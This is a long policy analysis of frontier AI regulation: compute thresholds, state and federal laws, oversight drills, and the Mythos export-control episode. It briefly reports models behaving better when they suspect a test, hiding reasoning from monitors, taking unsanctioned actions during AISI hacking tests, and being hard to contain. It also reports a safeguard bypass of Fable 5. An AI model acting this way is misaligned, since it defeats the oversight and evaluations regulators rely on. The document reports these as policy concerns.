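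A rule can also be too strict, or direct effort to the wrong risk. If a developer has 100 safety researchers and a rule requires 60 of them to test for a danger that turns out to be minor, only 40 are left to look for the serious one. If every jurisdiction has this rule, no developer can try a better use of those 60 people.

Suppose a common rulebook has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a mistake. With five independent rulebooks that are each as reliable, and a different developer under each, the chance that at least one avoids it is 99.97 percent. Other governments can then copy the better practice if they recognise it. They will probably notice wasted money fairly soon, but they may not notice that researchers are looking for the wrong danger until there is an accident.

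Overlapping rulebooks catch missing safeguards, but they also expose developers to more needless requirements. A developer that must obey all five rulebooks has to comply with a needless requirement in any of them, so it has a 67 percent chance of facing at least one.

### How independent are today's rulebooks?

California, New York and Illinois nearly share a single rulebook, partly out of a wish for uniformity. All three states' laws also rely on the companies' own safety frameworks, an approach that Ziosi and her co-authors call "trust but verify".

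This design allows some diversity among companies, so if one chooses a poor test or sets its danger threshold too high, another may do better. But the laws all rely on companies to set sensible limits for themselves, and competition could cause all of them to fail at this at once. The EU relies on companies in much the same way, though its officials see more of the evidence and can intervene.

California may soon depart from this approach. In November 2026 a state report recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. According to the Governor of California, it also proposed independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to cap the development and use of AI that can design its own successors. If legislators agree, California's rulebook will become much more independent of the others. A mistaken baseline would then affect every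 company the state regulates, much as the Basel risk weights affected banks. Companies could still do more than the baseline required.

The tests are another possible source of shared error. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test. Novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and researchers measure how much the model improves their success.

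Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warns that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role that companies and governments expect them to play. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all justify releases partly by arguing that the risk is below some upper limit. A test can't support such a limit once models can do everything in it. And if models behave better when they suspect a test, the same results could falsely reassure officials in Sacramento, Brussels and London. Regulators who rely on the same test results have fewer independent chances to spot a danger than their number suggests.

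### The 10^26 threshold

The clearest candidate for a shared mistake is the computing threshold, which all three state laws set at 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computing than that (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

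backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the count includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 counts too. A reply there points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. In that case Anthropic is a frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework. But its models below the threshold aren't "frontier models" under SB 53, so the law's release reports and incident rules don't cover them. A company with no model above the threshold has no duties under any of the three laws, however capable its models are.

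The EU's threshold of 10^25 provides some protection against this mistake. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. On those estimates, the EU's threshold covered about six times as many models as a threshold of 10^26.

A lower threshold could be the opposite mistake. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in November that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and favour rich laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models near 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That may be true of the largest models even if most Claude models are below 10^26. Europe's experience could help settle the argument, because small companies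 struggling with the rules would have a strong incentive to say so.

Still, the American and European thresholds both depend on computing power being a good guide to danger. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years. The EU's threshold would then miss the same ability the American one misses now.

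Other criteria are less tied to this assumption. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold, and Michigan's pending bill instead uses spending thresholds of $5 million on one model and $100 million on all the developer's models over a year. CSIS thinks the bill was aimed at models like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million. But as training gets cheaper, capable models would eventually fall below spending thresholds too, and officials who designate models by capability depend on tests of that capability.

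American law could also make a mistaken threshold harder to correct. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, when the department reviews SB 53's definitions each year, it must align with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would also use a threshold of 10^26. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes a power for a new official to raise the threshold, but none to lower it. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would correct one mistake in the state laws by requiring developers to report a theft of a frontier model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. But if 10^26 is too high, that duty wouldn't cover the theft of a dangerous model below the threshold, and no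 state could add a new reporting rule to fill the gap.

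## Can rules be rehearsed while the stakes are lower?

A computing threshold set too high does little damage while the models it misses can't do much harm. If officials find the mistake then, they can correct it before lives depend on it. The same is true of a reporting line that nobody answers or an emergency power that turns out not to exist. Governments can find out whether their own oversight works while its failures are still survivable, even if they never learn from statistics which rule is best.

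Suppose stopping a dangerous model takes five steps: someone notices the problem, someone reports it to the government, officials judge how serious it is, an agency issues an order, and the company carries it out. If each step has an 80 percent chance of going right and the steps are independent, all five go right only 33 percent of the time. If practice raises each step to 95 percent, the figure rises to 77 percent. But if no agency has the legal authority to issue the order, practising the other four steps will not stop the model.

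Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the US government should hire technical staff and settle its evaluation methods now, because an unprepared government may have to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans in advance, listing their triggers for action, the steps they would take and the resources they would commit. Drills would test the plans, and a company could forfeit a bond if it didn't act when its own trigger was met. Part of his reasoning comes from experiments in which people stopped paying to avoid a shared catastrophe once they were unsure where the danger began, because each doubted that the others would pay.

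Some people would begin with transparency. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for collecting information that legislators can use to write better rules later. Others prefer duties that apply only once a model reaches some dangerous capability. OpenAI has applied a version of this to itself. It slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 over possibly critical hacking risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company then announced that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold, and that only trusted testers would at first get the most powerful hacking abilities. The trigger changed a launch, though OpenAI had set the threshold and also decided whether Astra had crossed it.

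A third form is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under supervision, with some rules relaxed and limits on who can use it. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. A sandbox suits a product like a loan-scoring tool, because the regulator can cap the number of customers and make the company compensate anyone it wrongly turns down. Like any pilot, a sandbox depends on its limits for safety, so it suits a hosted model much better than published weights.

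### What would still work on a stronger model

A legal power to demand records or suspend a service remains just as useful as models improve, provided that the statute doesn't tie it to a definition that becomes obsolete. A secure channel for reporting stolen weights also works the same way however capable the stolen model is. Inspectors who have learned to read test logs and question engineers keep most of that skill as models change, though they need regular retraining.

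Contact lists carry over too, but they go out of date. If a fifth of the people on a list change jobs each year, only about half the entries are still right after three years. Mengesha similarly argues that monitoring systems turn into occasional check-ins unless someone keeps funding them.

Thresholds based on computing power are less durable because training keeps getting more efficient, and so are test methods, because models increasingly detect possible tests. Assumptions about how models behave can also go out of date. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch planned misbehavior, which works less well once the model can do that reasoning without writing it down.

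A government that rehearses with outdated tests could become more confident without becoming safer. It would do better to practise replacing those tests, for example by timing how long its staff take to adopt a new test after someone shows that the old one is unreliable.

### Crisis exercises

The American government held its first exercise with private companies on an AI security incident in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts worked through a simulated attack on a system that used AI and practised sharing information about it, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the exercise, held a second one and used the lessons to write a playbook. It explains how companies can report incidents and what the agency will do with the reports (CISA, 2025). The playbook is a concrete result,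 but sharing is voluntary, so companies can choose not to report embarrassing incidents.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which RAND, an American research institute, simulated a meeting of the National Security Council's top officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack cripples American infrastructure and kills dozens of people, and nobody knows who is behind it. The newsletter *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* recounts that the suspects ranged from China to terrorists to a rogue AI, and that each called for a radically different response. Officials could prepare by deciding in advance who will trace such an attack and which companies must hand over their logs.

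European governments have tried something similar. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI emergency. AI companies hold their own exercises. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, found executives planning for the political fallout from a catastrophe, mostly by educating members of Congress. OpenAI told her that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable.

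A tabletop exercise can show what people would decide, but not whether a company can cut off a model within an hour or whether anyone answers the emergency phone at night. To test those, a regulator would have to send a mock incident report without warning and see what happened.

Exercises also do little good if nobody acts on their findings. In October 2016, British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and its report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe one. When Covid-19 arrived just over three years later, the government had not carried out many of the recommendations, and its main plan was still for influenza. Although officials had rehearsed for a different disease, they had correctly identified a weakness in the country's pandemic response system.

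### The Mythos episode

The US government got an unplanned rehearsal in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it could find software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Roughly 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when Anthropic announced about 150 more participants (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

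This was close to a sandbox run by a company, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites reports that a group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos. A developer can at least lock intruders out of a hosted model once it finds them.

The White House considered requiring 90 days of testing before release, according to The Next Web, but President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made the review voluntary. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

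A week later, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everybody.

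The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but others can repeat such a test. If the result is right, the government forced a product's withdrawal over an ability that was already widely available.

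The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes treating an AI model as an export-controlled item as novel, and notes that the department had said in three advisory opinions that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that, without broader AI safety rules, the department may have had no tool except private, one-off orders like this one.

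On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also rejects harmless requests more often. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes the Commerce Secretary's terms, which included working with the government on future releases and telling it about malicious activity.

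The first two of the five steps went well. Amazon's researchers noticed a possible problem, and word reached the White House within days. The third went badly because, as Anthropic points out, the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was. Nuclear regulators have for decades shared a vocabulary for classifying incidents. The fourth step rested on a disputed reading of export law. The fifth was quick but crude. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that allied governments which had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems also lost access.

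These events are the best evidence so far for rehearsing rules while the stakes are lower. Because of the mistakes, customers lost 18 days and allies lost some trust, but the mistakes also exposed gaps that people could start to fill. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale with other companies. It rates a technique by how much an attacker gains from it, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic has also promised the government earlier access to models and asked for a statutory process to replace improvised orders.

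Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that Mythos was an easy case. Defenders with early access could patch their software within weeks, whereas vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer. The government also could not have switched off a model whose weights were already public.

### Are the stakes still low?

The rehearsal argument assumes there is still time to practise. No AI failure has yet killed people on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, but the incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, were intrusions into real systems. AISI also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Curi describes an attacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers.

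People inside the laboratories are worried about what comes next. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher leaving Anthropic as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

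OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

We don't know what share of the staff agrees with the anonymous sources, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the companies' replies didn't dispute the basic worry, and OpenAI had already restricted Astra. If laboratories do keep their best models to themselves, a review that starts shortly before release will give officials practice at the wrong stage. They would need practice in inspecting internal use, which the June order doesn't require.

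In October 2026, many insiders told Curi that they expected a major event between April and October 2027. Such forecasts are little better than informed guesses, but if they are right, New York's reporting office will have had less than a year of practice, and Illinois's audit requirement will not have started. For hacking, the low-stakes period may already be ending. Regulators probably have more time to prepare for the failures that would be hardest to undo, but nobody knows how much.

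### Complacency and stale rules

A quiet period can weaken the habits it was supposed to build. After three years of uneventful reports, a legislature may cut the office that reads them, and the remaining staff may stop reading closely. Reason Foundation worries that SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal risk, due even when nothing has changed, will become a formality. Unannounced drills are a better remedy than more paperwork because a failed drill gives officials something to fix in a year without a real emergency.

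The opposite worry is that early rules become difficult to change. Companies build compliance departments around them and auditors sell services based on them, so both have reasons to resist a change. Legislators usually address this with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it, or a review clause, which only requires someone to look at the law again.

An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide whether to keep a law, but they need not base that decision on evidence. Congress passed a ten-year ban on assault weapons in 1994 and let it lapse in 2004, while researchers still disagreed about what it had achieved. It set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. With frontier AI, if no disaster has happened by the expiry date, opponents can also say that the law was unnecessary, and the government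 could lose its inspectors and legal powers just as models become dangerous enough to require them.

Review clauses avoid that risk but may change nothing. California's technology department can recommend a new threshold every year, but the old one stays in effect until the legislature acts.

Treating the parts of a law differently would make more sense. Legislators could give the reporting channel, the staff and the emergency powers no expiry date, with courts and regular public reports to guard against abuse. They could set early expiry dates for thresholds and test methods, and let the regulator's proposed replacements take effect unless the legislature votes them down. If the legislature did nothing, the law would have a newer threshold instead of an outdated one or none.

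## Which decisions should be left to vary, and which should be common?

A legislature has to be chosen to set a threshold before anyone can decide when the threshold should expire. Americans have argued about which legislature that should be since 2025, and their proposals fall into four arrangements. Congress could leave states free to regulate frontier AI as they like, replace their laws with a single national rule, or set a national minimum that states may exceed (floor preemption). It could also let the states go first and harmonise their laws once the results are known.

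| Arrangement | What governments learn | Who bears a mistake | How to correct a bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state freedom | How different rules work, if their effects stay local | The state's residents if the harm is local; everyone if it spreads | Each state can change its own rule but not a neighbour's |
| One national rule | How that rule performs over time, with no state rules for comparison | Everyone | Congress or a federal agency must act, and states can't fill the gap meanwhile |
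| National minimum | What stricter rules cost and catch, but nothing about laxer ones | Everyone if the minimum is too weak; developers and their customers if a state adds a needless duty | States can add what is missing, but only federal officials can remove a bad federal duty |
| State trials, then harmonisation | Potentially the most, if Congress waits for results | As under state freedom at first, then everyone | States during the trials, Congress afterwards |

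A national minimum that states can exceed suits frontier AI better than most subjects, because a missing safeguard can lead to permanent harm, while a needless duty usually can't. Suppose a federal law has a 20 percent chance of omitting an important safeguard, and three states each have an independent 50 percent chance of filling the gap. A developer active in all three must follow the strictest law, so the chance that the safeguard is missing falls to 0.2 × 0.5³ = 2.5 percent. If federal law displaces state law, the chance stays at 20 percent. The drawback of letting states add rules is extra paperwork. If each state has a 10 percent chance of adding a useless duty, the developer has a 27 percent chance of facing at least one.

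The calculation assumes that states look for gaps independently. But New York and Illinois copied California's incident definition, including its gap, so the real protection could be much smaller.

### The fight over state laws

The first attempt at preemption offered almost nothing in place of the state laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of the 2025 budget bill, and supporters later shortened it to five years. In July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress in May to oppose the moratorium, arguing that states had acted against known harms, such as fake explicit images and voice-cloning scams, while Congress had not.

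In December 2025, President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order rather than by statute, threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He is right that the order alone cannot eliminate them, though the government can still win in court.

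The threat had some effect anyway. Virginia's lawmakers held back on AI legislation even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to name the state laws it considered "onerous", according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill died after the administration sent a letter about it (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). This is the worst combination for learning from experiments, because a state drops its trial and no national rule replaces it.

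The administration has a good argument about training. Its legislative framework of March 2026, quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, describes AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This supports a national rule, but it doesn't justify removing state rules before there is one.

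Supporters of uniformity also worry about cost. Frazier argues in *The Case for Private AI Governance* (The Regulatory Review) that laws with the same text can come to differ in practice as different courts and agencies apply them. He adds that the legal fees for a small change, such as updating a privacy policy, can take about a tenth of a start-up's monthly budget. The three frontier laws could diverge in this way, but his point about start-ups' legal fees mostly doesn't apply to them, because their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

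### Three years without state rules

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined duties much like California's with licensed auditors, and it would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Three years is a long time in this field, given that the best public model in June 2023 was GPT-4.

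Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported early reactions to the draft. NetChoice, an industry group, generally supported the effort but called the audits "aggressive" and feared for companies' trade secrets. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the bill would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. CAISI, the federal testing body that was to license the auditors, would also have lost its powers after three years, and Congress would then have had to renew them or start again.

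The most detailed argument came from Bullock (2026), who wanted a federal law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, he called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that passing it as written would do more harm than good. His case for federal action rests mainly on regulatory capacity. Illinois's auditors will compete for clients who prefer lenient audits, and the state has no general power to write rules that would prevent leniency. A federal agency could license auditors, revoke their licences, and set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. He gives the example of xAI, which satisfies California's law with a framework that describes its practices only cursorily.

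Bullock objects to how much state law the bar would displace. It would probably block a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as any stricter frontier AI law a state might pass in 2027 or 2028. He would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on a subject only where it replaces them with strong federal rules on the same subject.

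The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also warns that Congress can displace state law on the day a bill takes effect, but the federal evaluation methods and trained assessors would take years to build. In between, developers could face neither set of rules. A simple remedy would be to keep each state duty in force until the matching federal one is working.

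Dunne describes the draft as federalising the states' approach. This differs from the fourth arrangement, trials followed by harmonisation, because Congress would have harmonised before the trials had produced results. Harmonising that early removes the incentive to experiment that harmonisation gives states in Callander and Harstad's model.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. As Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains, it has three tiers of developer, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

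- A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years. It must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly compliance audit, and report catastrophic risks from internal use.
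- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation.

The spending test still leaves a gap. A start-up that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier.

The licensed verifiers would do more than Illinois's auditors, who check compliance. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, and could see unredacted records at any time. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be hard to apply, because a verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small and disputed chance of mass deaths. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

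The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent, and the order lapses after 45 days.
2. A final order needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lapses after 90 days.
3. To renew it, the Secretary needs a fresh finding.

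If a final order followed directly from a provisional one, the government could hold a model back for up to 135 days before it had to justify a renewal. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

This is a reasonable way to handle an irreversible decision under uncertainty, because the expiry dates keep a temporary hold from becoming a ban that nobody has defended. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, so they could no longer improvise with export controls on those grounds, as they did in June.

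The July bill would preempt less state law than the June draft. It would displace only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. It would leave in place laws of general application, rules for companies that deploy AI, protections for children, and states' control over their own purchases. The summary names California's, New York's and Illinois's existing laws as targets, although the clause refers to "new" state obligations, which could be read as sparing them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue under the federal rules. States would therefore lose most of their freedom to write rules for frontier AI but could still vary in how hard they enforce the federal ones.

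### After the election

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In the Senate, Republican and Democratic negotiators discussed a bill that would override state laws, require developers to design against catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe releases. They had published no text when Stan (2026) reported the terms in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

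Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November, about two weeks after the election, Trahan's office called for floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws survive. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, says strong transparency rules had once seemed the most a Republican Congress would accept. Her revised bill would also give evaluators embedded access to the largest laboratories, require reports of near misses, and let the government order specific corrections.

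The new position reflects a change in bargaining power as well as the summer's incidents, and it may not last. The House bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so Trahan will have to introduce it again, and President Trump, who wants a single national standard, could veto it. Obernolte backed the 2025 moratorium, and by accepting a floor he would give up much of what he wanted from the deal.

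### Minimums without a law

The administration has meanwhile set up a voluntary minimum standard. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

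On that timetable, companies may hire their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Still, if companies meet it, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any, and other governments could learn early whether there are enough qualified auditors. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding. A company can therefore leave the accord after a damaging report, which is when a minimum would matter.

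Britain wants something similar between countries. Prime Minister Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate the Manchester Compact, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a sensible place to try, because its members include the United States, China and the EU, where nearly all frontier developers are based. But it works by consensus and can't punish anyone, so governments could all endorse human oversight in general terms without changing anything.

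A duty to warn other governments would be easier to check. In 2005, two years after SARS, members of the World Health Organization agreed to report any event that might become an international health emergency, and to do so within 24 hours of assessing it. Each country kept its own hospitals and laws. The rule did not guarantee prompt warnings, and many governments accused China of sharing too little information early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but it gave them an agreed standard for judging China's conduct. A similar duty for AI could cover stolen model weights and models that copy themselves out of a developer's control.

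### Local choice, central comparison

A national minimum doesn't by itself ensure that anyone compares results. In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998), the law professors Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel proposed that local bodies choose how to meet broad national goals and, in return, measure and publish how well they do. A central body would compare the results and raise the minimum towards what the best performers had achieved, and the process would then repeat. Brandeis's version of experimentation, by contrast, doesn't require states to record anything for others to use.

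The owners of American nuclear plants do something like this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects plants, rates them and circulates lessons from mishaps, while a federal regulator enforces the legal minimum. The owners had a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They also had dozens of fairly similar plants to compare, and could count unplanned shutdowns. Frontier AI has only a few developers, but a central body could still compare how long testers take to get around each company's safeguards, or how soon each company's staff notice a mock theft of model weights.

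Frazier would leave most of the experimenting to companies. He argues that even a small start-up may have more users than Wyoming has residents, and that a company can measure a policy's effect and change the policy within weeks. Customers who dislike the result can leave. He concedes that this needs a competitive market and that companies may hide what they learn, so he wants regulatory sandboxes that reward them for sharing it.

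Frazier is probably right about safeguards that customers notice. A company that tests two ways of stopping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice can learn more in a month than a state legislature could in years. But customers are much less able to judge whether a company protects its model weights, and most of the people a theft could hurt aren't customers at all. Frazier objects to strict state laws because they bind outsiders who had no vote, but a developer that takes a catastrophic risk also imposes it on people who never bought its product.

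### A rule for dividing the work

Governments could set common rules wherever a single failure can harm everyone and differ on the rest, including audit methods, reporting formats and liability. The common rules would only require security for the most dangerous models' weights, set conditions for publishing them, require their theft to be reported, and create a legal power to order a temporary stop.

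Audit methods are the best thing to vary across jurisdictions. The same companies operate everywhere, which makes it hard to tell whose rule made them safer but lets two auditors examine the same company. Comparing their findings gives an estimate of how many breaches both missed, by the method biologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose an Illinois auditor finds six breaches of a developer's framework, a federal verifier using another method finds five, and three breaches appear on both lists. The verifier found half of the auditor's six, so it probably finds about half of all breaches, which suggests a total of ten. Together they have found eight, so about two remain undiscovered.

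The estimate will be too low if both auditors miss the same well-hidden breaches, so it works best when their methods differ. Both auditors also have to be honest. Bullock worries about auditors competing to be lenient with their clients, which is a reason for common rules on independence, even if everything else about the audit varies.

Reporting formats are a weaker candidate for variation. Officials would learn little from three different forms, and a developer dealing with a theft should not have to fill in all of them. Jurisdictions also need to use the same definitions so that incident rates can be compared. It would be more useful to standardise the report and vary how officials respond to it.

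Liability rules can vary more safely across jurisdictions, because a legislature can change a bad rule for future cases and courts already handle such differences. But liability can't replace a common limit. A developer worth $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. The White House would restrict variation in liability too, since its framework opposes state penalties on developers when other people use their models to break the law.

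### Where the line blurs

Most proposals would have the federal government regulate AI development and the states regulate its use, but many laws cover both. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to avoid sexual conversations with children governs use, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does rather than how legislators worded it. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced California's ban on selling certain pork, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same difficulty with laws that require paperwork before the release of systems that employers will later use.

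Floor preemption lets states keep laws that are "more protective" than the federal one, but it can be unclear which laws qualify. For example, a state could require developers to publish details of how they guard their model weights, which would help outsiders check the security but also help thieves plan around it. Courts could take years to decide whether such a law is more protective, and if a federal agency decides instead, an administration hostile to state laws could reject them all.

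One option is to follow the Clean Air Act, which lets California set its own vehicle emission standards if it determines that they are, overall, at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency can refuse permission only on a few grounds. Other states may copy California's standards but may not write their own, so carmakers face two sets at most. A similar rule for frontier AI would let one state experiment without subjecting developers to fifty different sets of rules. But that state's permission would not be secure. In 2025 Congress and the president cancelled the permission for three of California's vehicle rules, and California sued.

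The boundary will also move as models improve. A model that is harmless to publish this year could become dangerous once someone finds a cheap way to extend its training. A state official, an evaluator or a foreign government may be the first to notice. A national minimum would let a state act at once, but under the draft's three-year bar it would have to persuade Congress first.
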